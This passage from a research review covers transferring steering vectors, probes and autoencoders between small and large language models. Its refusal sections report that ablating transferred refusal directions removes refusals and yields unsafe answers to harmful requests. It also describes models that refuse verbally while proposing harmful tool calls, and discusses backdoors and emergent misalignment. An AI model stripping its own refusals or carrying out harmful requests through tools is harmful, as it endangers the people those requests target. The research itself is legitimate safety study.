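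Probes did better. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the activations of Pythia 70M was about as accurate in Pythia 160M as one trained on Pythia 160M itself. Chen and colleagues also tried probes based on a few autoencoder features. Without retraining, these probes beat randomly chosen features on most tasks but did poorly at classifying programming languages and natural languages.

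A whole autoencoder can also be carried over to a larger model, though it loses accuracy. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B left 21% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the carried version left 42% unexplained in the 9B model. A carried autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. In Pythia, starting from one cut the computation needed to reach a high accuracy by 30% to 50%, even counting the computation used to fit the map.

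To see which features carry over, Chen and colleagues had a language model write five new versions of each sentence with the same grammar but unrelated content. They called a feature structural if it was active on the original and all five new versions, and semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic. They then compared how much each feature contributed to predicting the next token before and after transfer.

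Structural features carried over fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to do either very well or very badly. One explanation is that large models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. Another, which Chen and colleagues also mention, is that structural features are active more often. These features account for more of the variance, so a map that minimises squared error preserves them first.

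A feature can also gain a side effect when it is transferred. One feature in GPT-2 Small switches off an attention head. In GPT-2 Medium, the transferred version switched off one head as intended but activated another.

### Shorter reasoning in models of up to 235 billion parameters

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer and often recheck steps that were already correct. *VERS* describes a direction that reduces this rechecking, found in Qwen3 1.7B and transferred to three larger models of the same family. The largest has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

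The direction comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. The activations came from 35 points in a single solution by the 1.7B model, where the model was about to express doubt. At each point, the edit replaced the last paragraph of the description, which predicts what comes next, with a prediction that the solution would continue. The direction is the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. During generation, the program adds the direction only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

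Training such an autoencoder is expensive even for a small model, so there is a good reason to carry this direction instead of finding it again. The map was a ridge regression on about 46,700 pairs of activations from web pages and reasoning traces. The table shows the results on 400 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on 128 harder competition problems:

| Qwen3 model | Strength | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH (points) | Tokens saved, hard problems | Accuracy change, hard problems (points) |
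|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings are similar at every size partly because of how *VERS* chose the strengths. It chose the strength whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's, from those that stayed within limits on lost accuracy and unfinished answers on development questions. The table therefore shows that the direction can produce this saving in much larger models, but not that it carries over equally well to all of them. The 235B model also could not be pushed much harder, because it reached the token limit in 39% of its answers at a strength of 2.

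The direction itself clearly matters. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 4% to 7% longer.

The carried direction saved more tokens than a difference in means from the larger model's own activations. This native direction saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model. But the carried direction also came from a better method. In the 1.7B model, where both directions were native, that method saved 31.3% on a similar test and the difference in means saved 20.1%. A fair comparison uses the same method for both directions, and *VERS* includes one on the MATH questions. The difference in means from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% of tokens in the 8B model, compared with 26.7% for the native version, a recovery of 82%.

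The loss of accuracy on hard problems carried over to the larger models along with the benefit. All four models lost between 3 and 7 points, perhaps because they skipped checks that would have caught mistakes. The 8B model lost less than the 1.7B model, but the differences between the 1.7B model and the two largest models could be due to chance. The MATH questions are a poor test of this loss, because the larger models answered 98% to 99% of them correctly without the edit.

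The autoencoder carried over only partly to larger models. *VERS* maps a larger model's activation down to the 1.7B model's space, has the autoencoder describe it in text and rebuild it from that text, and maps the result back up. This preserved 33% of the variance in the 8B model's activations and 39% in the 30B model's, compared with 63% in the 1.7B model. The two maps alone, without the text step, preserved 58% and 69%, so both the mapping and the text step contribute to the loss.

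The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model. *VERS* tested whether they reflected how much more or less likely the larger model was than the 1.7B model to express doubt after the same text. The rank correlations were only 0.07 to 0.19. Transferring a single vector to a larger model is therefore much easier than transferring a tool for reading that model.

### Safer tool calls

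A model can refuse a harmful request in words and still call a tool that carries it out. *PRISM* looks for a direction associated with such calls in a smaller model and subtracts it in a larger one. Its three pairs of models are Ministral 3 8B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen3.5 9B and 27B.

The direction describes how the activation just before the answer varies with the share of unsafe responses. The test scenarios give the model a set of tools and a harmful request, such as filtering job applicants by the income of their neighbourhood. The researchers recorded the tool calls the models proposed but didn't run them. They fitted the maps only on harmless tool-use prompts, so a map couldn't memorise the target's activations on the harmful ones.

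Subtracting the carried direction reduced the rate of unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 14B and by 35.15 points in Llama 70B. For Qwen, the procedure didn't select a strength for reducing unsafe calls because the model had made no relevant calls on the development scenarios.

The edits did little harm to legitimate tool use. Accuracy on 914 ordinary tool-use tasks changed by −2.84 to +1.20 points across all the edits tested. The harm was small partly because *PRISM* considered only edit strengths that lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on a separate set of tasks. The 914 tasks were all in English, while the unsafe requests were in five languages.

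The measured reduction in Llama 70B ranged from 12.38 to 38.62 points, depending on which of three language models judged the calls. Two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 calls they both assessed, and no human checked the labels. All three judges found a reduction, so the evidence that it exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

Random directions changed the rate by at most 1.63 points in the larger models. A stricter control used directions computed from shuffled labels, and in one Llama 70B test, one of these had a larger effect than the direction carried over from the smaller model. The carried direction may therefore be less specific to unsafe calls than the random control suggests.

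In Llama 70B, the edit acts on the second-to-last of 80 layers. Little computation remains after that point, so the edit may work mainly by making certain tool-call tokens less likely. *PRISM* also reports tests in simulated environments where the tools actually ran, but only with the smaller models, so we don't know whether directions carried over to the larger models prevent completed actions.

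### When a carried direction is worth using

A direction from a small model can have a specific effect in a much larger one. Chen and colleagues' 9B model almost never answered in German until they added the 2B model's German vector. Random directions didn't reproduce the effects in *VERS* or the reductions in *PRISM*. The largest gap in size was between the 1.7B and 235B Qwen models, a factor of about 138. Bello and colleagues ask whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion, a factor of 700, which is far larger than the gap in any of these experiments.

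Native directions usually worked at least as well as transferred ones when both were found with the same method. They recovered more of the intended languages (excluding the nine suspicious cases), did at least as well on format instructions, and shortened reasoning more. In *PRISM*, neither kind was consistently better. The charts from Lee and colleagues suggest that the two kinds performed about equally on multiple-choice behaviours.

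Transferring a direction from a smaller model therefore saves little effort for an ordinary concept. Computing a difference in means directly in the larger model takes only about 100 labelled pairs, while a transferred direction still needs a map between the models and a suitable strength. Transfer makes more sense when finding the direction takes a lot of work, as in *VERS*, or when one map can be used for many directions.

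Transfer from a smaller model could also help when a behaviour is too rare in the larger model to give enough examples, which is part of the motivation for *PRISM*. But if the aim is to reduce the behaviour, its rarity also limits the benefit, as in Qwen3.5 27B.

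## From larger to smaller models, and what decides whether transfer works

A direction from a large model can steer a much smaller one, and whether this works depends more on the texts used to fit the map between the models than on the difference in their sizes. Most of the evidence comes from *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, which covers 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers transferred directions from each model to every other, for a total of 110 ordered pairs.

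### Three directions and one measure

The researchers transferred three directions, each computed from labelled examples in the source model. The refusal direction is the average activation on 128 harmful requests minus the average on 128 harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so they counted how many of 64 harmless requests the target model refused.

The correctness direction separates right from wrong answers to 50 multiple-choice questions. The researchers used it only to read activations, not to steer the model. For each new question, they picked the answer whose activation extended furthest along the direction. They tested this on TruthfulQA and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The sentiment direction comes from 100 film reviews, and they used it as a probe on 500 others.

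Their measure of success is recovery, the share of the native direction's effect that the carried direction reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E$ is the share of requests the model refuses or of questions it answers correctly, and $E_0$ is the same share without the direction. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its native direction and 42% with one carried over from another model, recovery is $40/80 = 50\%$. Recovery can be negative or exceed 100%.

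The researchers left out targets whose native direction hardly works, because the ratio means little for them. Mistral 7B, for example, initially refused only 9% of harmful requests, so for refusal it served only as a source. For sentiment, they compared accuracies directly.

Each of the five runs of the main experiments used new examples, map texts and control directions. Random directions in the target model recovered 1% of the added refusal, and random directions from the source model sent through a map recovered 0%.

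### How much size matters

With the best maps, model size made almost no difference to how well refusal directions transferred. The direction from Llama 3.1 70B recovered 96% of the native effect in Llama 3.2 1B, and the direction from the 1B model recovered 101% in the 70B model. Transfers into the two smallest models averaged 97% and 102%. The average was 102% both within and across model families.

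ARC questions were the exception, because larger sources did better on them. Every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more on average, while the two smallest ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. This is probably because the two smallest models lack a good correctness direction to transfer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the native direction picked the right ARC answer 34% of the time, compared with 37% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Transferring this direction from a large model to a small one was therefore more reliable than the reverse.

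Chen and colleagues found that vectors for controlling output language failed to transfer from a larger model to a smaller one. Gemma 2 2B answered in Bulgarian 31% of the time and in Czech 42% of the time with its own vectors, but only 1% and 2% of the time with vectors from the 9B model. The Czech vector had also failed completely when transferred from the smaller model to the larger one, so the difference in size probably isn't the cause.

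### What the map was fitted on

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* directly tested how the texts used to fit a map affect transfer, by fitting several maps for each pair of models. One used only school maths problems, and another used ordinary questions from nine subject areas. Others added "task texts", which are unlabelled texts of the kind the direction is meant for. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. For correctness, they were the answer options of 200 questions per test, and for sentiment, 256 reviews. None of these texts were used to define the direction or in the final tests.

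| Texts used to fit the map | Added refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and similar texts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and task texts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task texts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |

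The native sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the map with task texts closed the gap. The map fitted on maths problems transferred almost nothing.

In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to name three jobs in computing while steering it with a refusal direction from Qwen 2.5 7B. When they transferred the direction through the map fitted on ordinary questions, the model listed the jobs as usual. When they used the map fitted with task texts, it replied "I can't help with that information", exactly as it did with its native direction.

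Refusal needs very few task texts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, recovery averaged 102%. Of the 500 runs, 97% reached at least 80%, and the weakest reached 44%. ARC needed more texts, and recovery rose from 43% with the answer options of 10 questions per test to 65% with 25 questions and 88% with 200.

A map can transfer a direction poorly even when its training data includes the right subject. The map trained on ordinary questions, 600 of them from ARC, recovered only 16% on ARC, with a margin of error that includes zero. Its training data contained only questions, whereas the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer.

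The same study measured how well the maps predict activations. A map fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variance on new texts from that subject. On the other eight subjects, its predictions were much worse than predicting each subject's average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects explained 47% on average, so covering more subjects barely reduced accuracy. Earlier reports that maps fail across subjects may therefore reflect narrow training texts rather than a mismatch between models.

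An earlier success also fits this explanation. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour learned in training. They trained their maps on each task's own data and used models with up to 3 billion parameters.

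### The coverage score

The penalty in ridge regression explains why the texts matter so much. Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's on all the relevant texts, apart from random noise:

$$h_B = A h_A + b + \varepsilon.$$

If $\delta$ is a difference in means in the source, the target's native direction is $A\delta$ on average. The fitted map is $M = C_{BA}(C_{AA} + \rho I)^{-1}$, as before. Since $C_{BA}$ equals $A C_{AA}$ on average, the carried direction is

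$$M\delta = A S \delta, \qquad S = C_{AA}(C_{AA} + \rho I)^{-1}.$$

The only difference from the native direction is the matrix $S$. It splits $\delta$ into components along the principal directions of the map's texts and multiplies each one by

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + \rho},$$

where $s_i$ measures how much the source activations vary along that principal direction. Where they vary a lot, the factor is close to 1 and the component survives. Where they don't vary, the factor is 0 and the component disappears.

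The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that is left after this step:

$$c = \frac{\lVert S\delta\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

For example, let $\delta = (3, 4)$, $\rho = 1$, $s_1 = 99$ and $s_2 = 1$. The factors are 0.99 and 0.5, so $S\delta = (2.97, 2)$. Coverage is 0.72, and $S\delta$ points 19 degrees away from $\delta$. If we add texts that vary more along the second direction and this raises $s_2$ to 19, the second factor becomes 0.95, coverage rises to 0.96, and the angle shrinks to about 1 degree.

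The researchers prove that the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried and native directions satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert A\delta\rVert} \ge 1.$$

To see why, let $e = A(I - S)\delta$ be the lost part of $A\delta$. For each component, the kept share $s_i/(s_i+\rho)$ and the lost share $\rho/(s_i+\rho)$ sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1. The lost part of $\delta$ therefore has length at most $\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, and $A$ stretches it by a factor of at most $\lVert A\rVert$. The sine of the angle is at most the length of $e$ divided by the length of $A\delta$, which gives the bound.

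The factor $\kappa$ is the most that $A$ stretches any direction, divided by how much it stretches the concept direction. Nobody knows $\kappa$ in advance, and the bound depends heavily on it. For refusal, the map fitted on ordinary questions had an average coverage of 0.88. With that coverage, the angle is at most 28 degrees if $\kappa$ is 1, but the bound allows any angle if $\kappa$ is above about 2.1. Fitting the map on task texts raised coverage to 0.995, which limits the angle to at most 30 degrees even if $\kappa$ is 5.

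The theorem shows that good coverage is enough for a good direction, provided the two models correspond linearly on the relevant texts and $\kappa$ isn't large. It doesn't show that any two models correspond in this way. A direction can still be good when coverage is low. For example, if $S$ halves every component, coverage is only 0.5, but the direction is perfect once we rescale it.

Coverage works better for judging a map than for choosing a source. Over more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation with recovery of 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. But these runs include both good and bad maps. Among refusal pairs that all used the map fitted on ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.05).

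The cut-off also depends on the task. Average coverage under that map was 0.64 for TruthfulQA and 0.58 for ARC, but recovery was 77% for TruthfulQA and 16% for ARC.

To choose a source, the researchers suggest a different test that needs no labels. They replaced the target's activation with the one the map predicted and measured how much the target's next-token predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised the average recovery for refusal from 54% to 67%. Always choosing the best source would have given 80%.

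### What the source model contributes

It may seem surprising that a 1B model can steer a 70B model as well as the 70B model's own direction does. Writing out the carried direction makes it less so:

$$M\delta = \sum_x w(x)\,\big(h_B(x) - \bar h_B\big), \qquad w(x) = \big(h_A(x) - \bar h_A\big)^\top (C_{AA} + \rho I)^{-1}\delta.$$

The carried direction is always a weighted sum of the target model's own activations on the texts used to fit the map, and the source model supplies only the weights. If those texts are harmful and harmless requests, and the weights are mostly positive for the harmful ones and negative for the harmless ones, the sum is close to the target's native refusal direction. Any source model that distinguishes the two kinds of request should produce such weights.

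But whoever collected the requests already knew which were harmful. The researchers found that a refusal direction computed directly in the target model, from 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, recovered 97%, compared with 103% for the direction carried over from the source model. They conclude that carrying a refusal direction over saves no labelling but shows that the models share the mechanism. The claim of a shared mechanism still needs a better control, because they sent random source directions only through the map fitted on ordinary questions. We don't know how much refusal a random direction would produce through the map fitted with task texts.

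Correctness makes a stronger case for transfer, because the weights contain information about which answers are right and the map's texts do not. On ARC, without labels, the main direction of variation among the target's own answer activations recovered −14%, while the carried direction recovered 88%, about as much as a direction computed in the target from 25 labelled questions (86%). Similarly, for sentiment, a probe carried through a map with 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

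### How recovery depends on strength

Recovery compares two effects at one strength, which can be misleading because the ratio between them may change with strength. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, studied the same kind of ratio, dividing a vector's effect when the model uses tools over several turns by its effect in ordinary chat. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.07 at one strength and 1.11 at another. In all five cases that allowed a comparison, it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others.

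*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* uses one strength per target for refusal, but one of the five runs also covered the other strengths. This table shows the share of harmless requests refused, averaged over ten targets:

| Strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native direction | 2% | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Carried, map with task texts | 2% | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
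| Carried, map without task texts | 2% | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |

The ratio is much steadier here than in Pinto's data. These averages give the map without task texts a recovery of 67% to 76% at every strength. The lower figure of 54% comes from averaging the pairs at each target's chosen strength. Refusals rise steeply around that strength, so a slightly weaker direction has a much smaller effect. Over the whole range, the reported recovery is 95% with task texts and 67% without them.

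### Removing refusal

Removal at first carried over less well than addition. When the researchers ablated the transferred refusal direction, recovery was 71% with the map fitted on ordinary questions and 82% with the map fitted on task texts. These figures exclude Gemma 2 27B, because ablating its native direction made every answer repetitive. The researchers added this exclusion rule after the main run. With the model included, the figures would be 72% and 75%.

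Task texts help removal less because ablation is applied at every layer but uses a direction from only one. A direction that fits at the middle layer may fit poorly at others. With a separate map and direction for each layer, recovery rose to 101%, with a 95% interval from 89% to 112%. The target models then refused 9% of harmful requests with carried directions and 8% with native ones, compared with 86% without edits.

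Some models were exceptions to these averages. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the carried directions left 40% of harmful requests refused even with a map at every layer, compared with 6% for the model's own directions. In Phi-3-mini, adding task texts lowered the recovery of the single carried direction to between 4% and 13%. This was probably because the researchers scaled all activations to length 1 before fitting the maps. Phi's own direction also failed when they computed it from activations scaled this way.

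These results come from a single run and cover only refusal. We don't know whether ablating other concepts also carries over.

### Weaker transfer in very small models

Other studies have found weaker transfer. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* cites Agarwal (2026), who reported that steering across model families works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters but less well in smaller ones. The two smallest target models in the newer study don't fit this pattern, since refusal directions transferred from another model worked about as well in them as their own.

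The two findings may still be compatible. Refusal is only one concept, and those two recoveries depended on maps fitted with task texts. Small models were also clearly worse as sources in some of the newer tests. With the map fitted on ordinary questions, refusal directions from Qwen 2.5 1.5B recovered 28% on average, the lowest of any source, while those from Llama 3.1 70B recovered 69%, the highest. The choice of target mattered even more, but recovery didn't follow the target's size. It was lowest in Qwen 2.5 7B (12%) and highest in Gemma 2 2B (81%).

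Transfer is also harder to measure when the target model is small. Six of the eight weakest runs with 16 task texts of each kind had Llama 3.2 1B as the target. Its native direction raised refusals by only about 50 points, so chance differences change the ratio more.

### Carried directions that did no better than random ones

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against transfer. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated requests, which is called emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters this way and counted how many of 115 answers contained unrequested code. Each model gave 4 such answers before fine-tuning and between 43 and 76 afterwards.

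Within each model, the direction was the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before. Subtracting it removed between 21 and 51 of the unwanted answers. In three of the models, random directions of the same length removed at most 2. Syed then transferred the directions between all 12 ordered pairs of models. Six of the transfers removed between 13 and 46 unwanted answers, but for all six, a random direction of the same length removed at least half as many. Syed concludes that transferred directions influence the target model without acting on the specific behaviour.

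Vector length may explain this result. All six successful transfers went into the three models where random directions had almost no effect at the native direction's length. In those models, at the same layer, random directions had a large effect at the carried direction's length. The carried directions were therefore probably much longer than the native ones, and adding a long enough vector in any direction disrupts the answer. Scaling every direction to the native length would be an easy way to check this.

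The position of the edit may have made the problem worse. Syed edited the last layer at the last token of the prompt, where a change can directly affect only the first token of the answer. Almost any strong edit there could stop an answer from starting with code.

Syed also fitted each map on only 115 prompts and used the same penalty for every pair. The result is a good reason to test transferred directions against random ones of equal length, but it doesn't show that better maps would also fail.

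### Reading carries over better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps between their three models on Wikipedia text. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81–91% of the native probes' above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect, which was less than the probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

This is weaker evidence for a difference than it looks. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The probe score also has a ceiling, so a probe can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its score. Measured by separation, carried probes kept 65–79%, more than steering did in nine of the 12 cases. Each of the three models also appears in several pairs, so the cases aren't independent. The gap was clearer for a third concept, whether the model can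 answer a question. Carried probes kept 89–96%, while carried steering vectors had 30–79% of the native effect in getting the model to respond that it didn't know.

These recoveries are far below the 102% for refusal. One likely reason is that the text used to fit the maps didn't cover the two concepts well. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance on new Wikipedia text but only 13–47% on the texts about the two concepts. They fitted the truthfulness texts worse than the sentiment texts, and steering recovered less for truthfulness (58% on average) than for sentiment (75%). For refusal, steering recovered 54% when the map was fitted on ordinary questions, which is in the same range. Sadeghi and Becker also suspect that the maps cause part of the loss, and refitting them with a few unlabelled answers and reviews would show how much.

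Steering Gemma, the largest of the three models, with vectors translated from the two smaller ones recovered 44–72% of the effect of Gemma's own vectors. This is less on average than the 62–81% recovered when steering the smaller models with vectors from Gemma. The difference agrees with the other evidence that larger models make good sources, but it could also be a peculiarity of Gemma. Sentiment vectors translated into Gemma produced 70% and 72% of the effect of its own sentiment vector, even though their cosines with that vector were slightly negative. A translated vector can therefore work even when its cosine with the native vector is low.

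### How similar the models are

A linear map can carry a direction from one model to another only if the two models arrange the relevant texts in a similar way. CKA, a common measure of this similarity, ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the choice of axes. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* reports an average CKA of 0.84 halfway through the models. Models from different families were only slightly less similar than models from the same family.

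*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a forum post about models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, reports a much larger difference. Llama 1B and 3B reached a CKA of 0.91 at their best-matching layers, while pairs from different families reached only about 0.2. According to the post, the usual formula inflates CKA if left uncorrected. Inflation probably isn't the main reason the two studies disagree, because the larger study got only 0.01 when it paired the texts at random, and inflation would have raised that figure too.

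The choice of texts is a more likely reason. A collection that mixes maths, law and Spanish contains large differences that any two models will represent, so their activations will look alike even if the finer distinctions don't match. High overall similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular concept will carry over.

### Using several source layers

Each map so far connects one layer to one other layer. Sudakov and colleagues tested pairs of small models, comparing such maps with their trained mix of source layers. The mix helped most when the models came from different families, where layers at the same relative depth are less likely to match.

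The probing test used probes trained to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. When a larger model's probe was applied to a smaller model's converted activations, the AUROC was 0.664 with the relative-depth rule and 0.693 with the mix of layers. The gain was negligible (0.654 to 0.658) when a smaller model's probe was applied to a larger model's activations. The mix also transferred vectors that suppress refusal better than the other maps did.

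These scores are modest. Sudakov and colleagues trained each map on only about 1,000 general instructions, so coverage may have been a problem here too. Nobody has yet combined a mix of layers with task texts. Doing so might help with concepts such as ARC correctness that don't fully recover with a single layer.

### Side effects after transfer

A carried direction can match the native one's intended effect and still do more damage elsewhere. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* includes one direct check for such damage, which counts answers with fewer than three words or with less than 30% distinct words. With every map, these answers made up at most 0.4% of the output steered by carried directions. This rules out a collapse into repetition, but the check would miss a fluent answer to the wrong question.

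For removal, the researchers also had a safety classifier judge the answers to harmful requests. It labelled 33–54% of them unsafe with carried directions, depending on the map, and 53% with native ones, compared with 6–8% for the unedited models. This confirms that the edits did more than remove the wording of a refusal. The classifier results don't measure effects on unrelated behaviour, and the study didn't test whether steered models kept their general knowledge or followed other instructions.

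Sadeghi and Becker applied the same limit on side effects to transferred vectors as to native ones, so stronger steering alone can't explain the transferred vectors' recoveries. However, the limit covers only side effects on neutral text.

The tests closest to real use involved transfer from smaller to larger models. *VERS* measured accuracy on maths problems, and *PRISM* measured accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks. There is no comparable test for directions transferred from a large model to a small one.

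Side effects may well get worse even when the intended effect carries over, as they mostly did when Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to other languages. To test whether this also happens between models, researchers could adjust native and carried directions until their intended effects match, then run both through a broad test suite such as SteerScope.
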